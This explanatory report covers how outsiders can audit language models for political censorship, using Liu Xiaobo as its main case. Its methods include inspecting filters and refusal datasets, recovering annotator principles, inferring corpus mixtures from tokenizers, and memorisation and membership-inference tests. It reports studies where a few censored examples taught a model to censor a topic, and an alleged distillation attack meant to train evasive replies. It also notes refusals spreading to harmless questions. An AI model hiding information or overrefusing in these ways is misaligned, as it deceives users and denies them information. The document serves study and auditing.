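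*Deep Ignorance* tested how such a filter affects a model. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Their strictest filter, a word list alone, removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a later stage with more specialised text. In the later stage, they also tried adding a classifier to review the documents the word list had caught, which cleared almost half of them and lowered the share removed to 4.96%.

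The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of hazardous biology, which required them to choose an answer without seeing the options side by side. On unrelated subjects they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The filtering remained largely effective after the team retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the hazardous subjects. But the models could still use a passage containing the answer when the team put one in the prompt.

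Outsiders can use this last result as a test. The researchers also tried a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of a subject, and models treated this way had trouble using the passage even though it contained the answer. Suppose a chatbot can't say who Liu Xiaobo was. If it answers correctly after reading a short biography, it probably lacked the information. If it still declines, the cause is something other than missing knowledge.

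The test can't show why the information was missing. A safety filter, a political filter and a subject that was rare even before filtering would all produce a model that lacks the information but doesn't refuse to answer. The *Deep Ignorance* models weren't chatbots, but a chatbot with such a gap might well make up an answer, as the model that called Liu a Japanese scientist may have done.

A political filter would probably leave more traces, however. Detailed laboratory knowledge appears mostly in specialist papers, while a famous dissident's name turns up in prize lists, news reports and other people's biographies. Blocking the main sources wouldn't remove all these mentions. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) describes a dataset that excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawlers but still contained part of a *New York Times* article, because another site had quoted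 it. To remove Liu Xiaobo completely, a developer would need to search every page for his name, and the model would then have less information about the Nobel Peace Prize too.

Seen from outside, safety filters and political filters differ mainly in what the developer admits. A user who finds that a model knows little about modifying viruses can often find a stated reason, whereas a developer with a political filter may not mention it. However, *Deep Ignorance* noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data without giving precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is no more precise. Users therefore can't tell how much harmless biology the filters removed along with the dangerous material.

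### When only a description is available

Stranisci and Hardmeier examined 55 technical reports and found that most developers don't release the filters they use. Google says in its Gemini report that it removes harmful content "based on our policies". The reports for ten models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, don't mention filtering for harm.

Without the filter itself, an investigator can't calculate removal rates, even from a fairly specific description. Stranisci and Hardmeier removed text that Perspective scored at 0.8 or higher, while Mendu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4. A developer who reports using Perspective could have chosen either threshold. Knowing which text a filter was built to prefer isn't enough either. Lucy and colleagues built two quality filters from Wikipedia with different methods, and the correlation between the filters' scores for the 50 topics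 was only 0.38.

The best substitute is to build several plausible versions of the filter and run them all. If every version removes a group's text at well above the average rate, the real filter probably does too. If the results differ between versions, the description isn't enough to draw a conclusion about that group. This approach is least useful for the keyword libraries that China's standard calls for, because what a political blocklist removes depends on its exact entries, which an outsider would have to guess.

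### Rebuilding a filter from two versions of a dataset

If a developer publishes a dataset before and after filtering, an investigator can recover part of the filter by comparing the two versions. This works best when the filter is a word list. No word on a surviving page can have been on the list, which rules out most of the vocabulary and leaves as candidates the words that appear only on removed pages. For example, if "Liu Xiaobo" appears on even one surviving page, the filter wasn't blocking that spelling of his name.

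Some of these candidates will be harmless words that disappeared by chance. C4's blocklist removed 21% of the text, so a harmless word that appears on three pages has about a 0.21³, or roughly 1 in 100, chance of losing all three. A large corpus has millions of rare words and misspellings, which would produce tens of thousands of false candidates. For a word on ten pages, the chance is less than 1 in 5 million. The chance is higher for words that tend to appear near listed words, as the slang of pornographic sites mostly does, because the calculation treats words as independent. The investigator should therefore check whether each candidate ever appears on a removed page that contains no other likely blocklist entry.

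A list of blocked websites is also fairly easy to recover, by looking for sites that had many pages before filtering and none after. A classifier is much harder to recover. An investigator can train an imitation on the kept and removed pages, and it may predict most of the original's decisions. But it will be least reliable on rare subjects, where it has few examples to learn from, and it won't show what text the developer used to train the original.

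These comparisons require two versions of a dataset that differ by a single filtering step. Several rules removed pages between the first and last versions of C4, and any of them could have removed a given missing page. A gap may also be intentional and harmless. RefinedWeb, for example, excludes Wikipedia because its creators expected developers to add it from another dataset, so a model trained on RefinedWeb may also have been trained on Wikipedia.

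## Reading the examples and preferences used in post-training

Filtering limits what a model can learn, but a model trained on Liu Xiaobo's whole biography can still refuse to discuss him. Refusals come mostly from post-training, which uses far less data than pretraining. DeepSeek's pretraining corpus for V4 has more than 32 trillion tokens, while *FalseReject* (2025) reports that Tulu 3, a large open collection of example answers, has 940,000 examples.

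A small number of post-training examples can outweigh a vast pretraining corpus because they only have to teach the model which of its possible replies to give. From the corpus, the model has already learned many possible replies to a question about a dissident, such as a biography, an official statement or a change of subject.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tested how few examples it takes to teach a model to censor a topic. They added some of DeepSeek-R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 examples meant to teach reasoning, and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. With 30 censored answers, the model censored 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82%, or 98.5% when all ten used the same refusal sentence. The censorship also spread to other sensitive Chinese topics, while the model's score on a maths test fell only from 84.6% with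 no censored answers to 81.2% with 30.

Ten examples were about 1% of that training set, and the model went through the set five times. Ten examples among Tulu 3's 940,000 might have much less effect. Qwen may also have been unusually easy to teach because it is a Chinese model.

### What the data look like

The simplest post-training data are example answers, each consisting of a prompt and the reply the model should imitate. Preference pairs contain a prompt, two replies and a mark showing which one an annotator preferred. For a question about Liu Xiaobo, one reply might describe his Nobel Prize and the other only his conviction, and training on the pair would teach the model to favour the account the annotator preferred. Developers may also write principles for a model to apply when it judges replies, and instructions for human annotators.

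Developers publish their principles and instructions more readily than the judgments based on them. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in 2022 Anthropic had annotators choose the more helpful and less harmful reply without a clear list of what counted as harmful, so the annotators' own views defined harm. Google DeepMind wrote much more specific rules for its Sparrow chatbot, in 23 subcategories, but kept the annotators' ratings private. When Anthropic replaced annotators with written principles, it published the principles but only a handful of the model's judgments based on them.

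### Inspecting an open dataset

The left-to-right ratios for OLMo 3's post-training data describe the overall lean of the text but don't show which questions the answers decline. An investigator can start looking for those by searching for stock refusal phrases. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists twelve, including "I apologize", "As an AI" and "I cannot". A sample is enough to find general patterns. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined 256 examples from a safety dataset and found that most refusals went on to give a reason. For a rare subject such as Liu Xiaobo, the search should cover the whole dataset, as with a pretraining corpus.

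Searching for a list of phrases misses refusals with unusual wording. Von Recum and colleagues instead started with some known refusals and converted every example in the dataset into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They looked for examples whose numbers were close to the average for the known refusals, had a language model check them, added the confirmed refusals to the known set and repeated the search.

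"Cannot or Should Not?" sorts 8,650 refusals into 16 categories, which cover things a model can't do, such as producing an image, and things it shouldn't do, such as revealing private information. Four annotators labelled a varied subset of 501 of these and agreed unanimously on a single category in only 27% of cases, partly because many refusals gave no reason. The scheme has no category for politics, so anyone studying political restrictions would have to add one.

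The investigator then calculates a refusal rate for each topic and compares mirrored questions. Suppose 30 of a dataset's 40 questions about Chinese dissidents are paired with refusals, compared with three of its 60 questions about dissidents elsewhere. The rates are 75% and 5%, and general caution about dissidents can't explain the difference. The other replies are worth reading too. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models answering in Chinese often sent users to official channels or gave heavily qualified help. A dataset that taught this behaviour could contain hardly any refusals.

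Refusal examples can change how a model answers questions on subjects the examples don't mention. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that models trained on refusals of toxic prompts also refused more than 20% of prompts that only seemed toxic. A model trained to refuse questions about violence might therefore also refuse a question about Liu Xiaobo's conviction for "inciting subversion."

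Examples of harmless requests can reduce this effect, so an investigator should count them too. *STAR-1* (2025) added 915 such requests to 1,000 safety examples. Two models then answered 78.1% of harmless borderline questions, up from 68.9%, while their average safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Ordinary data can also weaken refusal. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, did so in all 21 tests. The number of refusals in a dataset is therefore good evidence of what the examples teach, but it poorly predicts how the finished model will behave.

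The labelling guidelines can show what the developer wanted, but they don't determine what the pairs contain. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies differed mainly in whether the model engaged with subjects such as abortion at all, while Community Alignment's differed in the values and suggestions they offered. This is probably because PRISM's replies came from 21 models, and Community Alignment's came from one model that the researchers had asked for diverse values.

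### Recovering unwritten rules with Inverse Constitutional AI

Preference pairs record choices but not reasons, and there are usually too many to read. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices as the annotators. Among all lists of at most *n* principles, the best is the one with which the model matches the largest share of the original choices. The method has five steps:

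1. A language model reads each pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records which reply it favours, or that it isn't relevant.
5. The program discards principles that don't help to predict the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct predictions minus wrong ones and keeps the top *n*.

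Here is the fourth step applied to six invented pairs, each with one full answer and one refusal. Each of the last four columns shows whether a candidate principle predicts the choice, with a dash where the principle isn't relevant.

| Question | Annotator chose | Prefer full answers | Refuse politics | Refuse sensitive Chinese politics | Refuse dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Liu Xiaobo? | Refusal | Wrong | Right | Right | – |
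| What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989? | Refusal | Wrong | Right | Right | – |
| Who was the Russian dissident Alexei Navalny? | Full answer | Right | Wrong | – | – |
| Why did US troops shoot students at Kent State in 1970? | Full answer | Right | Wrong | – | – |
| How do I build a pipe bomb? | Refusal | Wrong | – | – | Right |
| How do I bake bread? | Full answer | Right | – | – | – |
| **Right minus wrong** | | **0** | **0** | **+2** | **+1** |

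The principle about Chinese politics scores highest, and the mirrored questions about Russia and the United States rule out a general aversion to politics. But "refuse every question about China" would also score +2, so separating the two would require another pair, such as one about the Great Wall. Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists of principles may explain the same data equally well, and that a principle that predicts the annotators' choices may not be the one they had in mind.

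The 10% threshold can exclude principles about rare subjects. The principle about Chinese politics applies to a third of these pairs, but in a real dataset it might apply to one pair in 1,000, and the program would discard it. An investigator should therefore extract the pairs on the subject and its mirror image first, and run the method on those.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of human choices between chatbot answers. They reversed the choices so that the right principles would conflict with the model's default preferences. GPT-4o derived principles from 65 pairs and used them to predict the choices in 65 others. It matched 66% of the reversed choices, compared with 27% when it picked the better answer without the principles. With 324 pairs in each group, the figures were 61% and 34%. The principles clearly helped predict the choices, but more than a third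 of the predictions were still wrong.

The team also looked for biases in about 13,000 real choices from three datasets. The principle "Select the response that provides a numbered list" predicted 73% of the relevant choices in AlpacaEval and 72% in PRISM. A principle favouring neutrality over information predicted 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies and more often chose the less neutral one. A model might therefore learn to give neutral non-answers if trained on PRISM's choices but to avoid them if trained on Arena's votes.

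A list of principles still doesn't specify what to do when two of them conflict. If "prefer full answers" stayed on the list in the example, it would favor one reply about Liu Xiaobo, and the principle about Chinese politics would favor the other. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model judging by a list of principles agreed with a simple majority vote of the same principles only 73% of the time. Different language models also applied principles differently, so a report of recovered principles should name the model that tested them.

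### What's In My Human Feedback?

Movva and colleagues first examine how the two replies in each pair differ. They call these differences measurable preferences, because annotators can only express a preference between things that differ. If both replies to every question about Liu Xiaobo are refusals, annotators cannot favour an answer over a refusal.

The method converts each reply in a pair into numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracts one set from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, breaks the difference down into 32 features, of which about four apply to a given pair. A language model describes each feature from five pairs in which it is strong, and a second model checks the description against 300 other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

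Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. In LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered a reply's win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with dangerous requests involving violence or crime lowered the win rate by 14 points. PRISM's annotators penalised both replies that declined to give an opinion on controversial topics (14 points) and replies that stated definite opinions (8 points). A developer who mixes these datasets may therefore be training a model on contradictory preferences about when to refuse.

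A strong effect can also mislead. In Community Alignment, replies that mentioned environmental sustainability fared 34 points worse. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, as when a user wanted an outfit for a formal event and one reply recommended renting or thrift shopping. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Investigators should read the pairs behind an effect before they call it a bias.

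Across five datasets, 43 of this method's 50 leading features significantly predicted the choices, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe replies. The features are still a simplification. An opaque model trained on the same choices predicted them better than guessing, and the features achieved on average 67% of that improvement, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

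The method can also miss a restriction on a single topic, because its features describe the replies rather than the questions. In the six invented pairs, refusals won three times and lost three times, so the feature "refuses the request" would have no overall effect. But refusals won both pairs about China and lost both about politics in other countries. Movva and colleagues removed all non-English conversations, so their results don't show how well the method works on Chinese data.

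### Traces of another model

Many post-training examples come from other models. For instance, 4,894 of von Recum and colleagues' refusals came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with existing chatbots. A developer who trains on such conversations also trains on the refusals in them, perhaps without noticing. Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, can give one company's model a bias inherited from another company's content restrictions.

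An investigator can look for the source of the examples by searching them for another model's name, stock sentences and habits. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Naseh and colleagues found that it skipped this step when it censored a reply. About 97% of the censored replies in their collection were formulaic statements in China's favour, and the rest were refusals. In a dataset made from R1's outputs, any political question answered without written reasoning would therefore be worth checking.

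Distillation doesn't always pass on a restriction. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples from R1. Naseh and colleagues gave them 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and none of the six censored more than 0.3%. One of the rare refusals named the model as DeepSeek-R1 and repeated R1's stock apology, so the 800,000 examples may have included a few censored replies. Together with the Taiwan experiment, this suggests that passing on a restriction depends on whether the examples include the restricted subject. Training on R1's outputs is, by itself, weak evidence that a model shares R1's restrictions.

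A search for names and phrases has limits because a developer can delete them, and because one model may pass traits to another through text that looks harmless. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studies this kind of transfer.

Training examples may also teach a restriction that did not come from the model that wrote them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts for more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude. In some of these, DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks the likely aim was to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, the examples might sound like Claude but apply a restriction that DeepSeek chose.

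Such prompts would be unusually direct evidence of intent, because the purpose of the examples would be written in them. But Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and uses the case to argue for export controls. It also didn't publish the prompts about dissidents, so outsiders can't check its reading of them.

### The same tools for safety and censorship

Writing careful replies to sensitive questions is also ordinary safety work. In their 2026 position paper, Ball and Hackemann argue that this overlap is built into alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The methods don't determine whose intentions count. A company can select annotators who share its views, brief them and keep only the preferences it likes. Written principles make this even easier, because the company can change them without collecting new ratings. Governments can impose their aims through law, and a company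 may apply the strictest country's rules to all its users to avoid the cost of separate versions.

They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. Training a model to hide who Liu Xiaobo was would meet the first condition. The second is harder to apply, since commercial interests influence much of what any company's product does.

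An experiment by Movva and colleagues, intended to improve safety, illustrates the overlap. They found LMArena pairs in which voters had preferred a harmful reply to a refusal, and reversed up to 1,000 of those choices. A model trained on the edited data to predict the preferred reply scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, and did no worse on other tests. Someone could use the same procedure to find and reverse pairs in which voters preferred a frank account of the Tiananmen Square massacre.

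In a technical report, the developer of either project could truthfully write that it "corrected preference data to reduce harmful outputs", so readers learn almost nothing about the technique's purpose from that description. DeepSeek's phrase "specialized safety data" is uninformative for the same reason. Readers can learn much more from the examples, because refusals about explosives and refusals about dissidents obviously have different targets. Mirrored questions can then show whether the refusals about dissidents protect one government in particular.

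Even then, the examples alone don't prove intent, because the developer may have copied them from another chatbot. The evidence of intent is much stronger if the guidelines name the subject or staff wrote the refusals themselves. China's internet regulator reportedly has developers prepare refusal prompts, which are evidence of this kind.

The main reply is that safety training needs these tools. Ball and Hackemann accept this and oppose a halt to alignment research. They cite reports of suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots and warn that criminals and terrorists could exploit models without safeguards. They also consider the libertarian view that adults should decide what to read and that ways around a model's restrictions protect people under repressive governments. Others think the danger is exaggerated, since a government can simply ban a foreign model, as China has done.

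A ban keeps foreign models out, but it doesn't make domestic ones follow the official line, so a censor would still want post-training. The safety argument is stronger, because the same methods that can hide a dissident's biography can also stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb. That argument justifies using the methods, and perhaps keeping some examples about weapons secret. It gives a developer much less reason to withhold its political examples, since publishing a refusal to discuss Liu Xiaobo wouldn't help anyone build a bomb.

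## Inferring the contents of a corpus that is kept secret

Most developers keep their pretraining corpora and post-training examples private. The data summaries now required by law name few sources, so they rarely show whether a model was trained on a particular website. Outsiders therefore have to look for traces of the corpus in the model's answers and in its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Server logs, contracts and court files can also help.

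### How a tokenizer records its training text

Nearly all current language models have tokenizers built by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It then recounts the pairs and merges again, until the vocabulary reaches a set size, such as 200,000 tokens.

Suppose the sample has only 12 words: "hat" five times, "in" four times and "had" three times.

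| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + a | 8 | ha |
| 2 | ha + t | 5 | hat |
| 3 | i + n | 4 | in |
| 4 | ha + d | 3 | had |

Someone who saw only the last column could tell that "hat" was at least as common as "in", and "in" at least as common as "had". Three more copies of "had" would have put it before "hat".

Developers often publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers can estimate their costs. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used the order of merges to estimate the mix of languages, code and other sources in a tokenizer's training text. Suppose an investigator has equally large samples of English and code. The letters "t" and "h" appear together 40 times in the English and 10 times in the code. A semicolon followed by a line break appears 30 times in the code and never in the English. If the tokenizer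 merged the semicolon pair first, that pair must have been at least as frequent. Writing *e* for the share of English:

- 30(1 − *e*) ≥ 40*e* + 10(1 − *e*), so English made up at most a third of the text.

Suppose the tokenizer also merged "t" and "h" before a double equals sign, which appears 20 times in the code and never in the English:

- 40*e* + 10(1 − *e*) ≥ 20(1 − *e*), so English made up at least a fifth.

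A real list of merges gives a huge number of these inequalities, because each merged pair must have been at least as frequent as every other pair at that step. Some will contradict each other because the investigator's samples never exactly match the developer's text. The investigator therefore looks for the mix that violates them least.

Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With five languages, the estimated shares were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points. The error was about 1.3 points with five types of source, including books, web pages and Wikipedia, because English texts of different types share most of their vocabulary. Poorly matched samples also increased the error, which typically rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7 when the team used Wikipedia to analyse tokenizers trained on web pages in ten languages.

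The estimates for commercial models are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on text estimated to be 99% English. Code made up an estimated 63% of the text for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 58% for the tokenizer of the first two Claude generations. The estimated share of text in languages other than English rose from 3% for GPT-3.5 to 39% for GPT-4o. Anthropic then kept Claude 3's tokenizer private. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a model can run without the order of its tokenizer's merges, so other developers could hide that order without hiding the whole tokenizer.

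These figures can show that a model was probably trained on very little Chinese, as with Meta's first Llama, whose tokenizer was trained on text containing almost none. They can't show whether the Chinese text came from state newspapers or from dissidents. An investigator could add these two sources as categories, but telling them apart would probably be at least as hard as telling English books from English web pages.

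In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) estimate how often individual tokens occurred in a corpus. A token's number in the vocabulary reflects when the tokenizer created it, and the relationship between number and frequency is similar in very different corpora. The team therefore learned this relationship from known corpora and applied it to SmolLM, whose training data is public. The average error for single tokens was about 5.7%, but copying another corpus's frequencies, position by position, gave errors of only 8% to 11%. For the overall mix, the error was about 6%, compared with 9% for Hayase and colleagues' method. The team couldn't check its estimates for ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, whose corpora are secret, although some of its members work on Qwen at Alibaba.

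Another method, Data Proportion Detection, starts from text the model generates, according to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026). It may work poorly on chatbots, because post-training changes what they write.

### When the tokenizer and the model learned from different text

The main weakness of tokenizer evidence is that the developer may have built the tokenizer from different text than it used to train the model. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the first Llama's training data and web pages about 82%. From the tokenizer, Hayase and colleagues estimated 23% books and 11% web pages, and they suspect Meta built the tokenizer from different text. Their method may also overestimate books. Its estimate for books was at least 7% for every tokenizer they studied, and 15% for GPT-2's, although OpenAI had collected GPT-2's training text from web pages.

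Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's first 100,000 merges came from GPT-3.5. The docs.rs software page *tiktoken 3.7.0* lists GPT-4o's vocabulary, from May 2024, for OpenAI models up to GPT-5.6, and says that DeepSeek's V4 kept V3's vocabulary apart from some special tokens. A reused vocabulary can't reveal anything about text the developer collected after the vocabulary was built.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) provides direct evidence of the mismatch between the tokenizer's corpus and the model's. Land and Bartolo looked for tokens that were nearly absent from a model's training data by picking out candidates from its weights and then testing whether the model could repeat them. GPT-NeoX, whose developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same corpus, had 10 such tokens among the 993 most suspicious. OLMo used the same tokenizer but was trained on a different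 corpus, and had 178.

### Unusual Chinese tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary

The day after OpenAI released GPT-4o, doctoral student Tianle Cai listed the 100 longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary. Only three were common in everyday conversation, and the rest were phrases from gambling or pornography, according to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024). Spammers insert such phrases into unrelated websites to attract search engines.

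In a larger study, *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six experts label all the vocabulary's Chinese tokens longer than two characters. About 41% concerned pornography or gambling. OpenAI's previous vocabulary had no such tokens, and a classifier found only six among roughly 10,000 long tokens in DeepSeek's. This is strong evidence that OpenAI did little to remove Chinese spam before it built the tokenizer. DeepSeek may have filtered more carefully, or it may have had much more ordinary Chinese text.

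The team also tried to estimate how much of GPT-4o's Chinese training text was spam. One token is the Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress, and its position in the vocabulary suggests that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of that text. When the researchers mixed such pages into The Pile at that rate, a new tokenizer gave her name nearly the same position. The 0.5% figure is therefore possible if the rest of OpenAI's text resembled The Pile, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did. On a public corpus, the method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, but the true figure was 2.14%.

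The vocabulary also contains political phrases, including the official slogan "socialism with Chinese characteristics". The slogan must have been fairly common in the text used to train the tokenizer, but critics of the Communist Party also quote it, so the token doesn't reveal a slant. The absence of a token for Liu Xiaobo's name would be even weaker evidence, because very few people's names are common enough to become tokens.

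It is harder to tell whether the model itself learned from the spam. GPT-4o could explain 88% of normal Chinese tokens but only 44% of the polluted ones, and it often failed even to repeat them. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary splits the same phrases into smaller pieces, repeated them all, so the phrases weren't the problem. Zhang and colleagues think that the polluted tokens appeared in GPT-4o's pretraining data but not in its later training data. Sander Land offered MIT Technology Review a different explanation for such failures: developers may remove spam from the model's data after building the tokenizer. If he is right, many of these tokens come from text that OpenAI collected but did not train GPT-4o on.

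*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a forum post, tests the tokens one by one. A model receives each phrase as a single unit, without access to its characters, so it should be able to translate the phrase only if that token appeared in its training data. GPT-5 translated some of the strange tokens correctly every time and others never. The post selected tokens by the size of the numbers that represent them in an open-weight OpenAI model. A reader objected to this method, but the objection doesn't affect the translation results, which are good evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on text containing some of these phrases. That text may not have been spam, because some of the phrases also appear on GitHub in lists of words for moderators to block.

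### Memorisation tests

In a memorisation test, an investigator gives a model the start of a distinctive passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. The passage could come from Charter 08, the manifesto for political reform that Liu Xiaobo helped to write. If the model reproduces the next 20 words exactly, luck is a very unlikely explanation. Even with a 50% chance of guessing each word, it would get all 20 right only about once in a million attempts.

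A test like this needs several controls:

- The chatbot's web search must be off, or it may simply look up the passage.
- The passage should come from the middle of the document, because news reports and reference works often quote openings and famous lines.
- The investigator should run the same test on passages of similar style and length that the model can't have seen, such as unpublished translations. If it completes those too, the wording is predictable.
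- Each passage needs many attempts, since a chatbot's answers vary.

Researchers have found that models complete phrases from Chinese state media 3% to 10% of the time. Such rates can be informative about a model's training corpus if the rate for comparable phrases is close to zero.

Success shows that the model learned from some copy of the passage, but not which copy. A model could have learned Charter 08 from a human rights website or from an article attacking the charter. Memorisation can also support other evidence. For example, Hayase and colleagues' estimate that 7% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer came from books fits an earlier finding that the model had memorised many copyrighted books.

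Failing to extract a text from a model is much weaker evidence about the corpus than succeeding. Models memorise mainly passages that appeared many times in the training data, and a developer may train a chatbot not to recite long texts or block such output with a filter. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models on 14 books. In most cases it recovered nearly exact text from at least part of the first chapter, but after that the output often departed from the book. The study describes its results as a loose lower bound on what the models had memorised. Some open-weight models have memorised far more than such tests usually reveal. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work that reconstructed certain books almost completely from them.

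### Membership inference

Researchers use membership inference to try to determine whether a document was in the training data, even when the model can't recite it. The usual methods measure how well the model predicts the document's words, since a model tends to predict text better if it has trained on it. Text that is easy to predict also scores well, so the better methods compare the score with another model's score on the same document or with the same model's scores on similar documents.

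These methods have mostly failed on pretraining data. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) finds that they do no better than guessing under rigorous conditions. A large model is typically trained on each document only a few times among trillions of words, so one document has very little effect on its predictions. Developers also remove duplicates, which reduces the effect further.

Some earlier successes at detecting whether a document was in a model's training data came from flawed comparisons. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) cites work showing that the documents known to be in the training data often differed in other ways from those known to be outside it. If the outside documents were all newer, for instance, a test could succeed just by detecting mentions of recent events. The best control would be a copy of the model trained without the document,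 but only a company with enormous computing resources could make one.

Researchers have responded by looking for easier targets, such as the tokenizer, which takes little compute to train. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) test whether a tokenizer was trained on a whole dataset rather than a single document. They train many tokenizers with the dataset and many without it, find the tokens that appear only when it is present, and check how many of these are in the target tokenizer's vocabulary. For example, OpenAI's vocabularies contain "davidjl", from a Reddit username.

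On vocabularies of 200,000 tokens, the test scored 0.771 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one dataset that was in the training text and one that wasn't, it would rank the included one higher about 77% of the time. Jain and colleagues improved on this by giving more weight to rare tokens. A rare token may be in the vocabulary only because a particular dataset repeats it, whereas a common word would become a token anyway. But their method had mixed results when they required very few false positives, which matters if the result will be used to support an accusation. Even a correct result shows only that the developer used the dataset for the tokenizer.

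Membership inference also works better on smaller sets of data from later training. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares the versions of a model from before and after that training, and focuses on words that the later version predicts wrongly. This requires the probabilities the models assign to words, which many chatbots don't reveal. But if a developer has released both versions of an open-weight model, an investigator could use this kind of test to check whether a known set of refusals was probably in the post-training data.

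### Tests for gaps in knowledge

If a chatbot says it has no information about Liu Xiaobo, it may never have learned about him, or something may be stopping it from answering. An investigator can turn off web search and ask about him indirectly, for example by asking who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, who the husband of the poet Liu Xia was, or what Charter 08 was and who helped write it. A model that names him has some information about him. If the model gives vague answers, multiple-choice questions can help, but there should be several, because a model that guesses among four options will get one question right a quarter of the time. It would guess all the answers to five such questions correctly only about once in 1,000 attempts.

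The investigator also needs to know how well the model answers questions about ordinary obscure facts. A tool such as infini-gram can help find people whose names appear in an open corpus about as often as Liu Xiaobo's. The comparison should include dissidents from other countries and people with no political importance. Counts from unfiltered Chinese web text would also account for pages about him that censors deleted before anyone collected them. If the model answers questions about the other people well but not questions about him, the rarity of his name is unlikely to be the reason.

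| Asked about him directly | Asked around the subject | Asked about equally obscure people | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses or says it doesn't know | Correct | Correct | The model has the information, and something blocks the direct answer |
| Wrong or doesn't know | Wrong | Wrong | The model knows little about any subject this rare |
| Wrong or doesn't know | Wrong | Correct | Text about him was missing, or a restriction also covers the indirect questions |

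To separate the two explanations in the last row, the investigator can use the test based on *Deep Ignorance* and check whether the model answers when given a short biography. This works less well if the developer has trained the model to claim ignorance instead of refusing, because the model might drop that claim once it is given the answer.

The first row rules out lack of knowledge, but an overcautious safety rule could still be the cause.

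### Records outside the model

A website's owner can search its server logs for visits by crawlers that identify themselves, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. Anyone can also look up a page in Common Crawl's public index to see whether and when the archive captured it. A record in either place shows that a developer could have had the page, but not that the page survived filtering. A missing record is only weak evidence that the developer lacked the text, because some crawlers hide their identity and other websites may have copied it.

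A developer that has a licensing deal with a publisher probably has the publisher's material. Reddit, for example, announced agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024. But the contracts are rarely public, and a deal may let a chatbot display current articles without allowing the developer to train on them.

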